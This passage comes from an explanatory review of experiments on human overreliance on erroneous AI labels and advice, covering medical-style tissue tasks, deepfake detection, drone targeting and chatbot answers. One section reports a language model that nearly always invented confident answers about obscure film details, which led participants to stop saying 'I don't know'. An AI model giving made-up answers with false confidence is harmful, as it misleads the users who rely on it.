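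Prevalence also affects what people learn from experience. At 1% prevalence, the clinic's staff would see 11 false alarms for every true one, even though the system correctly labels 90% of patients. This could produce a strong "cry wolf" effect. Misses would be so rare that staff might work for a long time without discovering one, and they would have little experience to make them wary of negative labels.

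### What each error costs

Believing a label is different from acting on it. A doctor may think that a positive label is probably wrong and still order another test, because missing a disease would be much worse than testing a healthy patient. If correct decisions cost nothing, the rule for keeping the expected cost as low as possible is:

Act if the probability of illness > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

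Suppose a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. At 1% prevalence, a patient with a positive label has an 8.3% chance of being ill, so the doctor should order the test even though 11 out of 12 positive labels are wrong. At 50% prevalence, a patient with a negative label still has a 10% chance of being ill, so the doctor should order the test for that patient too.

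This makes it harder to tell why a participant rejects many negative labels when half of the items are positive. The participant may think the system is inaccurate, or may accept its stated accuracy but consider a miss too serious to risk. Wiczorek and colleagues gave ten points for a right answer and took away ten for a wrong one, so both errors carried the same penalty. But students who were looking for a "threat" may not have considered the two errors equally bad.

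A false alarm can do more harm than a miss. A false-positive prompt in radiology can send a healthy patient for further tests, and a false accusation of fraud can lead to someone losing their job. If a false accusation is 20 times as bad as missing a fraudster, the threshold for acting on a positive label rises to about 95%, so a label that is 90% likely to be right isn't enough.

### Which labels people follow on suspected deepfakes

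In *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied Meyer's distinction to AI labels on deepfakes, synthetic images or recordings that people use to deceive. They analysed responses from 390 people in the United States, who judged whether photographs of faces were real or synthetic. Each person saw 32 faces with labels from one simulated AI and 32 with labels from another.

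The researchers described one system as having a false positive rate of 3%, meaning that it labelled 3% of real faces "synthetic", and the other as having a rate of 30%. In fact, half of each system's labels were wrong, with equal numbers of false positives and false negatives. About half of the participants first read two accounts of harm from synthetic images, such as a fake kidnapping.

Zhou and colleagues counted how often participants followed "synthetic" labels (compliance) and "real" labels (reliance). Real and synthetic faces were equally common under each label, so their figures also show how often participants answered "real" overall, and how many percentage points higher the rate of "real" answers was under "real" labels than under "synthetic" ones.

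| | "Synthetic" labels followed | "Real" labels followed | "Real" answers overall | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accounts of harm, stated rate 3% | 59% | 67% | 54% | 26 points |
| No accounts of harm, stated rate 30% | 53% | 74% | 61% | 27 points |
| Accounts of harm, stated rate 3% | 57% | 70% | 57% | 27 points |
| Accounts of harm, stated rate 30% | 63% | 72% | 55% | 35 points |

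People followed "real" labels more often in all four conditions, which would mean that false negatives misled them more than false positives did. Zhou and colleagues relate this to the "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some content make content without a warning seem more credible. But participants may have been inclined to think that faces were real whatever the label, and the study had no unaided group to rule this out. The follow rates also combine right and wrong labels, so they don't measure how often people followed the deliberately wrong ones.

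Among people who had not read about harm, a stated false alarm rate of 30% made them less willing to accept "synthetic" labels and more willing to accept "real" ones. The second change is odd, because they had learned nothing about how often the system missed synthetic faces. Zhou and colleagues think they may have assumed that a system with many false alarms would have few misses. The last two columns show that the labels influenced people about equally at both stated rates, but that people answered "real" more readily at 30%.

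People who had read accounts of harm followed more "synthetic" labels from the system with the higher stated rate. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these readers preferred too many warnings to too few. However, the accounts had not made them more worried about the risk, which they rated at 4.78 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for people who had not read the accounts. It therefore isn't clear why the two groups behaved differently.

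Trust ratings did not reliably predict whether people followed either label. The average rating was 3.75 out of 7 for the system with the lower stated rate and 3.62 for the other.

The deepfake results do not establish that people generally follow false negatives more than false positives. Vicente and Matute compared the two errors directly in their tissue task and found no significant difference.

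### How people judge a system after its errors

Müller's experiments examined how people judge a system rather than whether they follow it. In each of three experiments, 33 people watched sequences of ten images of people near railway tracks. Red highlights, which Müller had placed by hand, marked everyone an AI had supposedly detected. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100. An instruction video explained that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not assess danger.

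Systems that detected everyone scored about 95. In the second experiment, misses lowered the average score more than false alarms did. The average fell to 65 when the AI missed someone and to 79 when it highlighted an object, such as a safety vest or a poster.

But ratings varied greatly between misses. The average rating in the three experiments was between 36 and 45 when the AI missed a person on the tracks close to the train, and between 80 and 85 when it missed someone far away and off the tracks. In both cases, the person was relatively hard to see. Participants had heard that the AI couldn't judge danger, yet they rated it lower for mistakes that could have led to a collision.

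Nearly all the false alarms were off the tracks, so the overall comparison was uneven. When Müller compared only errors off the tracks, misses close to the train scored lower than false alarms there (69 against 78), but there was no reliable difference farther away. This fits the finding by Madhavan and colleagues that visible errors of either kind have similar effects, but people also penalise dangerous errors more. A few participants wanted the AI to highlight objects such as a pram on the tracks, although this would strictly have been a false positive.

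How obvious a miss was mattered less than how dangerous it was. In the first experiment, missing someone who was hard to see lowered the rating by 29 points from the perfect score, and missing someone in plain sight lowered it by another 12. Müller notes that people who were hard to see also tended to be farther from the train, so some of the 12 points may also reflect danger.

A false alarm lowered ratings less when the AI had also missed something. In the third experiment, adding a false alarm to a miss lowered the average rating by about 6 points, from 71.5 to 65.1, whereas false alarms alone had lowered it by about 16 in the second experiment. *When Errors Cut Both Ways* (Su, 2026) tested the same combination in an AI that labelled restaurant reviews. Trust fell further when the system made both errors than when it made only misses, but with 51 participants in six groups the difference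 was not significant.

False positives vary in seriousness too. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Each person saw a classifier label 14 images with either no mistakes or one false positive, which came first, last or at a random point. The researchers chose severe and non-severe mistakes using ratings from a separate group of 117 people.

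Trust afterwards averaged 3.03 out of 5 in the groups assigned to severe mistakes and 3.27 in those assigned to mild ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. Some people who had seen the mistake first said that the correct labels that followed had restored their confidence. One participant wrote that the system "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

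Freel and colleagues' results aren't strong evidence that late, severe errors do particular damage in high-stakes settings. The researchers draw that conclusion because all the significant differences between individual groups came from the military scenario. But compared with no mistake, a severe final mistake lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military scenario and 0.55 in the social media one, and scenario had no significant effect in the main analysis, alone or in combination with the other factors. When the researchers left out the groups that saw no mistakes, severity and timing still had significant effects, but the evidence that a severe mistake was especially harmful at the end became weaker (p = 0.08).

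Freel and colleagues left out false negatives because people in their preliminary test had reacted differently to the two errors, so their results can't show which error reduces trust more. They also asked about trust right after the last image, when a final mistake was still fresh and trust had no chance to recover. Participants didn't have to decide whether to accept another label after that, so we don't know whether lower trust would have made them better at rejecting the next false positive.

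## Experiments with a simulated diagnostic AI that makes one kind of error

A fair comparison of false positives and false negatives requires a task in which both errors are equally common and equally easy to spot. The tissue-sample task that Vicente and Matute published in 2023 nearly meets this standard, because changing one line of the instructions turns a false alarm into a missed disease. In most versions, the AI's labels stop after a while and the volunteers continue without them, which shows whether they keep making the same errors.

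### How the tissue task works

Volunteers first learn whether mostly dark cells or mostly light cells mean disease. They practise on six samples and then classify the same six again in random order. Anyone who gets fewer than five right repeats the practice. Vicente and Matute exclude those who fail again, so everyone in the results could apply the rule.

The main task has 60 samples, ten for each of six ratios of dark to light cells: 80/20, 70/30, 60/40, 40/60, 30/70 and 20/80. The simulated AI always mislabels samples with one ratio (40/60 in 2023) and labels the rest correctly.

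Volunteers see at least ten correct labels before the first wrong one, which probably makes them follow the labels more often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, notes that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later.

Errors that always occur on the same kind of sample also differ from occasional errors because a volunteer can spot the pattern and reject all ten wrong labels. Volunteers who miss the pattern may come to treat it as part of the rule.

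### How many wrong labels people follow

In the first experiment of 2023, students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten mislabelled samples (22%), compared with 0.69 for those without it. (A table in the same paper gives 19% rather than 22%, a difference too small to matter here.) A minority of the students with the AI probably made most of that group's errors. The standard deviation would have been about 1.3 if each of them had had the same 22% chance of following each wrong label, and about 4.2 if 22% of them had followed all ten wrong labels and the rest had followed none. It was 3.17, which is nearer the second case.

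Vicente and Matute recruited participants online for the next two experiments. These participants followed more of the wrong labels, 35% in one experiment and 37% in the other, while people without the AI misjudged 6% or 7% of the same samples. In both experiments, errors increased from the first five mislabelled samples to the second five. Vicente and Matute suggest tiredness, habit or growing trust as reasons. If habit is the cause, people who use a system every day may follow wrong labels more often than participants did in these short sessions.

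People do this task almost perfectly without help, so an obvious objection is that they don't need an AI for it. Vicente and Matute reply that organisations also introduce AI to save time and staff, or to help people who get tired, and not only where it is more accurate than people. They add that people may follow advice they doubt because they would take the blame if they overruled it and were wrong. That is plausible in a hospital, but it can't explain much here, since the volunteers weren't accountable to anyone.

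### Errors that continue without the AI

In the second experiment of 2023, volunteers classified another 25 samples after the labels stopped. Those who had worked with the AI still misjudged 18% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 5% for those who had never had it. Vicente and Matute call this inheriting the AI's bias. They found the same kind of error in their 2026 experiments. The figures below for those experiments come from volunteers who received no warning about the AI.

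| Experiment | Errors with the AI | Errors after the labels stopped | Errors by people who had not used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | 35% | 18% | 5–6% |
| 2023, third | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, first | 29% | 19% | no such group |
| 2026, second | 30% | 28% | no such group |
| 2026, third | 35% | 24% | 4–6% |

*All figures are for the mix that the AI mislabelled.*

The AI's errors also influenced how volunteers classified samples it had never labelled. In the second phase, volunteers saw five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In the second experiment of 2023, people who had used the AI classified an average of 2.91 of the five in the direction of its earlier errors, compared with 2.15 for people who hadn't used it. In the third, the averages were 3.72 and 2.65.

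Errors in the third experiment did not fall as volunteers worked through the unaided phase, so Vicente and Matute think the volunteers had learned a new criterion from the labels rather than just being slow to start looking carefully again. The evenly mixed samples also support this interpretation, because inattentive people would guess on those samples but would have no reason to guess in the AI's direction.

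Research with other tasks also suggests that advice can change how people judge for themselves. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* tested AI advice on diagnosing diseases, including influenza and dengue. An AI trained on unbalanced data made people worse over time at allowing for how common each disease was, while people advised by a balanced AI improved, even in the estimates they gave before seeing its advice.

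Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared a system that recommends an answer with one that helps people weigh hypotheses. The 290 participants performed equally well with both, but with recommendations they needed less evidence before deciding and their errors shifted in one direction, which a study measuring only accuracy would have missed. Experts were as susceptible as novices.

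Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, treated the tissue task as a model of medical training. Participants who had used the biased AI again made more errors than unaided participants, both with the AI and afterwards. This is especially worrying for trainees, who may have no earlier habits to return to. None of these experiments tested people days or weeks later, so they don't show how long the inherited errors last.

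Practising the task alone first did not protect volunteers from the AI's errors. In the third experiment of 2023, half of the volunteers began without the AI and misjudged 7% of the 40/60 samples. Once they started using the AI, they misjudged 37%, the same share as people who had used it from the start. Lack of skill can't explain these errors, because the volunteers had just judged such samples accurately on their own.

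### False positives against false negatives

The 2023 experiments included both kinds of error, since half of the volunteers learned each rule, but Vicente and Matute did not report the results separately. They noticed a difference only in their first experiment of 2026, with 175 students. Those who received false positives followed more wrong labels than those who received false negatives (p = 0.003).

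This result had two possible explanations. People may think that missing a disease is worse than a false alarm, and therefore accept a doubtful "positive" more readily than a doubtful "negative". Or the rule itself may matter, because everyone who received false positives was looking for dark cells and everyone who received false negatives was looking for light ones. Vicente and Matute separated the two in their next experiments by making the AI mislabel the 60/40 samples instead:

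| | Mix that the AI mislabels | Dark cells mean disease | Light cells mean disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | 40/60 | False positives | False negatives |
| **Second and third experiments** | 60/40 | False negatives | False positives |

False positives should still mislead people more if the type of error mattered, but false negatives should mislead them more if the rule mattered.

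The second experiment had 198 participants, and about half of them first read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. They misjudged these shares of the mislabelled samples while the AI was on:

| | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | 35% | 24% |
| **Warning** | 15% | 19% |

Unwarned people made more errors when the AI gave false positives, as Vicente and Matute had predicted, but warned people made slightly more when it gave false negatives. Across both groups, the average error rates were 25% with false positives and about 22% with false negatives, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.269). The 11-point gap among unwarned people was not significant either. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the true gap in that group could plausibly range from 4 points more errors with false negatives to 26 points more with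 false positives.

The 35% may also overstate the effect of false positives. People in the false-positive groups misjudged 9–10% of the 40/60 samples, which the AI labelled correctly, compared with 2–3% in the false-negative groups. This gap is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps the rule that light cells mean disease is harder to apply. If so, part of the extra error with false positives comes from the rule and not from how people respond to a false alarm.

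The third experiment, with 243 people, repeated the second and added a group that never used the AI. Vicente and Matute don't give separate averages for the two kinds of error, but they describe the same tendency for people to make more mistakes when the AI gave false positives. The result was closer to significance this time (p = 0.060).

But that test is hard to interpret because it included the 78 people who saw no labels. For them, "type of error" meant only which colour stood for disease. If false positives had misled people more, the gap should have appeared only in the groups with the AI, but Vicente and Matute found no sign that it differed between groups (p = 0.618). However, unaided people made so few errors that any gap among them could only have been small.

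These results do not show that people follow both errors equally often. The second experiment was designed to detect a difference of about 14 percentage points between the two errors, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The overall difference was in the same direction in all three experiments, and pooling the second and third with equal weight gives p ≈ 0.035.

But the results don't establish that false positives are more persuasive either. The second and third experiments both paired false positives with the rule that light cells mean disease, so pooling them doesn't remove the possible effect of that rule. The first experiment paired false positives with the other rule, and people still made more errors with them, which is the best evidence that the type of error matters. However, that result was unexpected and prompted the other two experiments, and surprising results often shrink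 when researchers repeat the test. Any difference is probably small compared with the effect of the AI itself, which added about 30 percentage points to the error rate in the third experiment.

Vicente and Matute offer another reason for the weak results. Their volunteers were laypeople judging imaginary patients, and may not have thought a missed disease was any worse than a false alarm. The researchers didn't ask them about this, and suggest that future studies measure how serious participants think each error is, or give the two errors different consequences. Physicians, who know the harm a missed diagnosis can do, might well respond differently.

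### Warnings and stated error rates

The first 2026 experiment mainly tested ways of describing an AI's accuracy. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. Vicente and Matute rounded the true error rate of 16.7% to 20% for simplicity.

| What volunteers read | Errors with the AI | Errors after the labels stopped | Their estimate of how often the AI erred |
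|---|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| 80% correct | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% | 22% |

*The two error columns cover only the mix that the AI mislabelled.*

The averages fall in the order that Vicente and Matute expected, and they conclude that stressing an AI's errors protects people better than stressing its accuracy. Their statistical tests give that conclusion little support. Only the "20% wrong" and no-information groups differed significantly, and only in the second half of the samples that the AI mislabelled (p = 0.022). By then, the no-information group was following more wrong labels than before, while the "20% wrong" group had stayed cautious.

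The two wordings did not differ significantly (p = 0.997 after correction for multiple comparisons, and about 0.4 without it). The experiment therefore gives some evidence that telling people the error rate helps, but hardly any that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct". Vicente and Matute cite earlier work by Kim and Song, who also found that people accepted less AI advice when they knew how accurate the system was, however the researchers phrased it.

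People who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy gave the closest estimates of its error rate, yet followed the most wrong labels. Their estimates don't show that they noticed the errors. Everyone overestimated the error rate, and this group may have come closest only because it caught fewer mistakes. Someone who accepted three of the ten wrong labels could have caught at most seven mistakes in 60 trials, or 12%.

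People can resist the errors in this task only if they know which samples the AI gets wrong, which an overall percentage doesn't show.

A general warning gave mixed results. In the second experiment, people who had read that AI systems "are not infallible" misjudged about 17% of the mislabelled samples, while people who hadn't read it misjudged 30% (p = 0.005 across the whole experiment). But when Vicente and Matute repeated the test, the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Warned people misjudged 32% and unwarned people 35%, compared with 4% for people working alone.

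Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people in the third experiment after the labels stopped. Warned people then misjudged 15% of the samples and unwarned people 24%, compared with 6% for people who had never used the AI. Only the unwarned group's error rate was significantly higher than that 6%. But testing whether the warning worked requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups with each other, and they did not differ significantly.

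Using a faulty AI did not lower people's trust in medical AI. After the third experiment, those who had used it rated their trust at 6.2 or 6.3 out of 9, whether or not they had read the warning, compared with 5.8 among people who had never used it.

The warnings caused no obvious harm, since people who knew the AI's error rate were just as accurate on correctly labelled samples. But the task could hardly have revealed any harm, because a correct label matches what anyone can see in the sample, so a volunteer who ignored the AI completely would lose no accuracy. Vicente and Matute acknowledge that warnings can create too much distrust, citing Gaba and colleagues, who found that people were less likely to trust a fair model if it came with a warning about bias.

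### When telling people to be sceptical doesn't help

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, asked 131 people either to classify images as real photographs or AI-generated, or to sort images of geometric shapes into two types using complicated rules. Participants first judged 216 images on their own. At least a day later, they repeated the task with labels from a simulated AI. The labels were about 90% accurate at first. Their accuracy fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks, then returned to 90%.

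All participants read that the AI was very good but could make errors. One group also read that some errors can be obvious to people, that intuition is useful for spotting the others, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

| | Neutral instructions | Told to be sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers matching a wrong label | 46% | 44% |
| Final answers matching a right label | 86% | 85% |
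| Improvement in d′ with the AI | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The instruction did almost nothing to reduce overreliance. Its clearer effect was to slightly reduce how much people gained from correct labels, by about 0.13 on the d′ scale. TRR 318, the study's parent research project, announced that calls for scepticism tend to worsen performance. The overall result doesn't support so strong a claim, because the plausible ranges for 0.89 and 0.85 overlap almost completely. Only one of the study's four experiments favoured the sceptical group, and the other three showed no effect or a slight disadvantage.

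Alone, participants had a d′ of 0.95, which corresponds to about 68% right answers if they favoured neither category. They would therefore have matched about a third of the wrong labels without seeing them, so the 44% and 46% do not show that the AI misled people on nearly half of its errors.

The studies may disagree partly because they compared different things. Vicente and Matute compared people who had read about errors with people who hadn't. Everyone in the study by Peters and Scharlau knew that the AI could be wrong, so the extra instruction encouraged scepticism but added little information. The difficulty of the task probably matters too. In the tissue task, a sceptical person can look again and see the right answer, but a second look at a convincing fake photograph may not help, so the sceptic has to guess which labels to reject.

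Seeing errors didn't teach people to reject them either. Participants trusted the AI less after its accuracy dropped, and their trust did not recover when its accuracy did. Yet they performed as well with it afterwards as before the drop, so they apparently kept using its labels. Peters and Scharlau compare their instruction to the disclaimers that chatbots show before a conversation. They cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer did reduce overreliance, possibly because it stayed on screen throughout.

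People may register that a label is wrong without being able to use that information. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026) tested this in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* with similar geometric shapes, showing the two shapes in each pair up to a tenth of a second apart. Participants judged which shape came first, and the researchers used these judgements to estimate how much visual information each person could take in at once. This capacity was lower when the labels were wrong, so participants had processed the mismatch in some way. However, the researchers found no sign that this helped them judge the labels.

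### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If warnings are unreliable, a more forceful remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with invented criminal cases in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A simulated AI gave its own verdict, "high" or "low", which participants could confirm or change. Its verdict on the third defendant contradicted the witness statements.

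One group judged each defendant before seeing the AI's verdict, and the other group afterwards. In the case that the AI got wrong, 66.2% of the first group judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of the second. This gap is not strong evidence for judging first, because the first group had not yet seen the wrong verdict. After they saw it and could confirm or change their judgment, only 43.2% were right. At the same step, 34.2% of the second group were right, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

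Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's wrong verdict, 10 who had judged first and 15 who hadn't. Most of the others who answered wrongly chose "medium", as did 45% of all participants. They didn't believe the AI, but they didn't trust the witnesses enough to overrule it. A yes/no task can't record this kind of influence, and counting only the 17% who adopted the AI's verdict would greatly understate the harm it did.

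In a second experiment, Agudo and colleagues removed the more ambiguous witness statements and gave 260 people nine cases, three of them with wrong AI verdicts. Judging a case before seeing the AI's verdict again failed to protect people from its errors. Among those who judged first, 31.3% were right about all three of the wrongly labeled cases after seeing the AI's verdicts, and 21.1% adopted at least one wrong verdict. In the other group, the figures were 29.5% and 24.2%.

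Agudo and colleagues still recommend that people judge first and then get a second opinion from the AI, which might catch their mistakes. Because wrong advice can spoil a good first judgement, they want a third party, such as an independent auditor or a committee, to settle disagreements. This arrangement would preserve a record of the person's judgement before they saw the AI's advice, but it would also remove much of the time savings that make such systems attractive.

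The second experiment also allows a comparison of false positives and false negatives, although Agudo and colleagues did not design it for that purpose. Participants rated guilt from 0 to 100 without the AI's verdict on the screen, and only one group had already seen it. If the system is meant to detect guilt, calling an apparently innocent defendant guilty is a false positive.

| | Average rating before seeing the wrong verdict | Average rating after seeing it | Shift towards the AI |
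|---|---|---|---|
| **False positive: witnesses suggest innocence** | 18.1 | 28.2 | 10.1 points |
| **False negative: witnesses suggest guilt** | 79.8 | 70.8 | 9.0 points |

*The "before" and "after" ratings come from different groups of people.*

The two errors shifted people's ratings by almost the same amount. If one had shifted them more, the group that had seen the AI's verdicts would have given higher or lower ratings than the other group on average across both kinds of case, and Agudo and colleagues found no such difference (p = 0.747). The task and the kind of harm are different here, since a false positive could send an innocent person to prison. The result doesn't support the idea that false positives are generally more persuasive.

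## Planted errors in faces, target images, news posts and chatbot answers

Volunteers in the tissue task could see the right answer in the sample. Someone who asks a chatbot about a film they have never seen has nothing to compare its answer with. A wrong label on the sample tests whether people check an AI's output, while a wrong answer about the film tests how far they take advice on something they don't know. Five sets of experiments cover both situations and some that lie between them:

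| Question that participants answered | Participants | Wrong outputs | Comparison | Could people have known better without the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this face real or synthetic? | 295 | 40 of 80 | Guidance credited to human experts; an earlier unaided group | Usually: unaided people were right about 70% of the time |
| Did this drone target carry an enemy or an ally symbol? | 135 and 423 | About half, at random | Participants' own first answers | Often, but only from memory: 72% and 65% right at first |
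| Is the claim in this post true? | 1,354 | 8 of 24 image labels, in one of three groups | A group with correct labels and a group with none | Sometimes, from general knowledge |
| Is this headline true? | 2,159 | 4 of 40, with another 15 "unsure" | People with no fact-checks; people with human ones | Sometimes, if they knew the news |
| What was this small detail in a film? | 3,132 | 16 of 18 stored replies | People without AI | Rarely: about 27% right |

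### Faces that people can judge for themselves

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) showed people 40 photographs of real faces and 40 synthetic faces made by AI. Each face came with a prediction that it was real or synthetic. Some participants read that the prediction came from a trained algorithm. According to Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*, others read that it came from 100 people with expertise in facial recognition. Both kinds of guidance mislabeled 20 of the 40 real faces and 20 of the 40 synthetic ones.

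The study tested whether participants would check the guidance against the face shown beside it. This was hard because the researchers had picked faces that people in an earlier study classified correctly 64% to 84% of the time.

Participants followed 76% of the correct AI guidance and 45% of the wrong AI guidance, so on the whole they did not follow it blindly. They followed guidance credited to human experts at almost the same rates, 76% and 42%, and the small differences could easily be due to chance.

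People working alone would also have misjudged some of these faces. Pearson and colleagues compare their participants' overall accuracy of 66% with 67% for people working unaided and find no significant difference. Against the 67% baseline, wrong AI guidance raised the error rate by 12 percentage points, from 33% to 45%. But the paper also lists average accuracies of around 72% for people in the earlier study on the chosen faces. If 72% is the fairer baseline, wrong guidance added 17 points of error, and participants would have been more accurate overall without guidance.

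People were poor judges of how much they had used the guidance. Those who said they had always used it followed it on only 50 of the 80 faces. They were also the least accurate, at 62%, compared with 70% for those who said they had not used it at all.

The university warned in its announcement that AI tools may be "uniquely placed" to bias people. The warning is based on Pearson and colleagues' finding that, among participants with AI guidance, those who felt more positive about AI performed worse. They found no such relationship among participants with human guidance, but that doesn't establish a difference between the groups, and on average people treated the two sources alike.

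### Targets that people had to remember

In an earlier study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants received advice only after the evidence had disappeared. They imagined that they controlled an armed drone. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with an ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

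When the robot disagreed, participants switched to its answer 58% of the time in the first experiment, run in a laboratory, and 67% in the second, run online. Their accuracy on these trials fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second.

UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the university's announcement of the results, reports that accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, but that applies only to trials in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people kept about 98% of their answers, so accuracy over all trials fell by roughly half as much, to about 63% in the first experiment and 53% in the second. The announcement also reports that about two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds, but that figure is a share of decisions, not of people.

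Participants were selective about when they switched. If they were right at first on 72% of the disagreements, the averages from the first experiment imply that they gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. The same calculation for the second experiment gives 70% and 62%, which conflicts with the researchers' finding that people there also changed wrong answers more readily, so the 41% may need some caution. Average initial confidence was 66% among those who kept their answer and 49% among those who switched.

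Comparing the robot with the face guidance requires counting all of the robot's wrong advice, including when it agreed with a wrong answer. In the first experiment, people ended up with the robot's wrong answer about 66% of the time, although their first answers would have matched it only 28% of the time. That rise of 38 percentage points is two to three times the rise for faces. Part of the gap is probably because people couldn't look at the symbol again. But the robot's in-person replies to each participant may also have contributed, and in the tissue task wrong labels raised the error rate by as much as 30 points even though people could see the cells.

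Following the robot may also have been sensible given what participants believed, which is the usual objection to tests of this kind. The robot had said it could make mistakes, but nobody told participants that its advice was random or whether their answers were right. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. The experiments are therefore clearer evidence that people overestimated an unfamiliar machine than that they failed to check it.

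The robot's agreement was as uninformative as its disagreement, yet it made people about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale. Their confidence rose as much when their first answer was wrong as when it was right. The robot's appearance mattered much less. Being in the same room as the robot made no detectable difference, and in the second experiment people switched their answers 68% of the time with a talking humanoid and 65% of the time with a box that displayed text.

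Later work suggests that the result depends on what people ask the machine to judge. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, a robot or a human advised participants on moral dilemmas in military decisions. Many participants questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none of those advised by the robot described following it blindly. Such self-reports can be unreliable, as the face study shows, but it's plausible that people defer to a machine about what was in a picture and resist its advice on whether an attack is right.

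### Questions that few people can answer

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions that hardly anyone could answer. They asked about six small visual details in films, such as the animal on the bow of a pirate ship or the vehicle a character drives. Few websites describe such details, so the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always made up an answer. Participants typed their own answers and could decline to answer at any time.

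In the first of five experiments, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored replies. This time the shares were 44% without the AI and 3% with it.

The next three experiments also tested the effect of money. Half of the participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing.

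| | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right answers without AI | Right answers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Third experiment, accuracy unpaid** | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| **Third experiment, accuracy paid** | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| **Fourth experiment, accuracy unpaid** | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| **Fourth experiment, accuracy paid** | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| **Fifth experiment, accuracy unpaid** | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
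| **Fifth experiment, accuracy paid** | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the three unpaid comparisons, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Two of the 18 stored replies match accepted answers, so a person who copied every reply would have scored about 11%. Unpaid participants with access to the AI did no better, which suggests that most of them adopted nearly everything it told them. In the third experiment, access to the AI also raised their average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

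Payment helped a little. Paid participants asked the AI for fewer answers than unpaid ones (4.9 versus 5.4 out of six in the third experiment, and 4.5 versus 5.3 in the fourth) and got more questions right, but they still rarely admitted ignorance. Under the payment rule, the average paid participant in the fourth experiment would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it, while declining every question would have cost nothing.

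The advice affected people even when they hadn't asked for it. In the fifth experiment, the AI's reply appeared automatically beside each question, as summaries do in many search engines, and people's willingness to say "I don't know" almost disappeared again.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one costs, people should answer whenever they think they are more than 50% likely to be right. Paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 74 in the third experiment, so answering was consistent with what they believed. Their mistake was being so confident, though that may have been a reasonable guess about chatbots in general. When the researchers put the same questions to three newer chatbots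 in July 2026, the chatbots often got five of the questions right, although all three failed on the vehicle.

The fall in accuracy shows that the AI replaced some answers that would have been right, but the scoring may exaggerate how much people knew. "A car" counted as correct for the vehicle and "a cat" for a character's pet, so people without the AI could score with an obvious guess. Someone who copied the AI's more specific "Fiat 500" scored nothing.

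The loss of "I don't know" answers is easier to interpret, because people can notice their own ignorance even when they can't check the AI. Colleagues or readers who receive a confident wrong answer have no signal that they should look further. In the criminal-case experiments by Agudo and colleagues, many participants moved to "medium", but they had witness statements that contradicted the AI. People with no evidence of their own became more definite, perhaps because they had nothing to weigh against the AI's answer.

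Other recent studies also find that people struggle to spot wrong chatbot answers. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of wrong answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine at 3.62 on average, only slightly below the 3.77 they gave right ones. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's first answer was right and worse when it was wrong. Those who understood chatbots better did better when the first answer was wrong, so knowing how chatbots fail may help even people who don't know the subject.

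### When a label about an image becomes a verdict on a claim

Even a correct label can mislead people if they read more into it than it means. Social media platforms have begun to mark images as "AI-generated", and lawmakers hope that this will help against misinformation. Such a label describes only where an image came from, and both AI-generated images and genuine photographs can accompany true or false stories.

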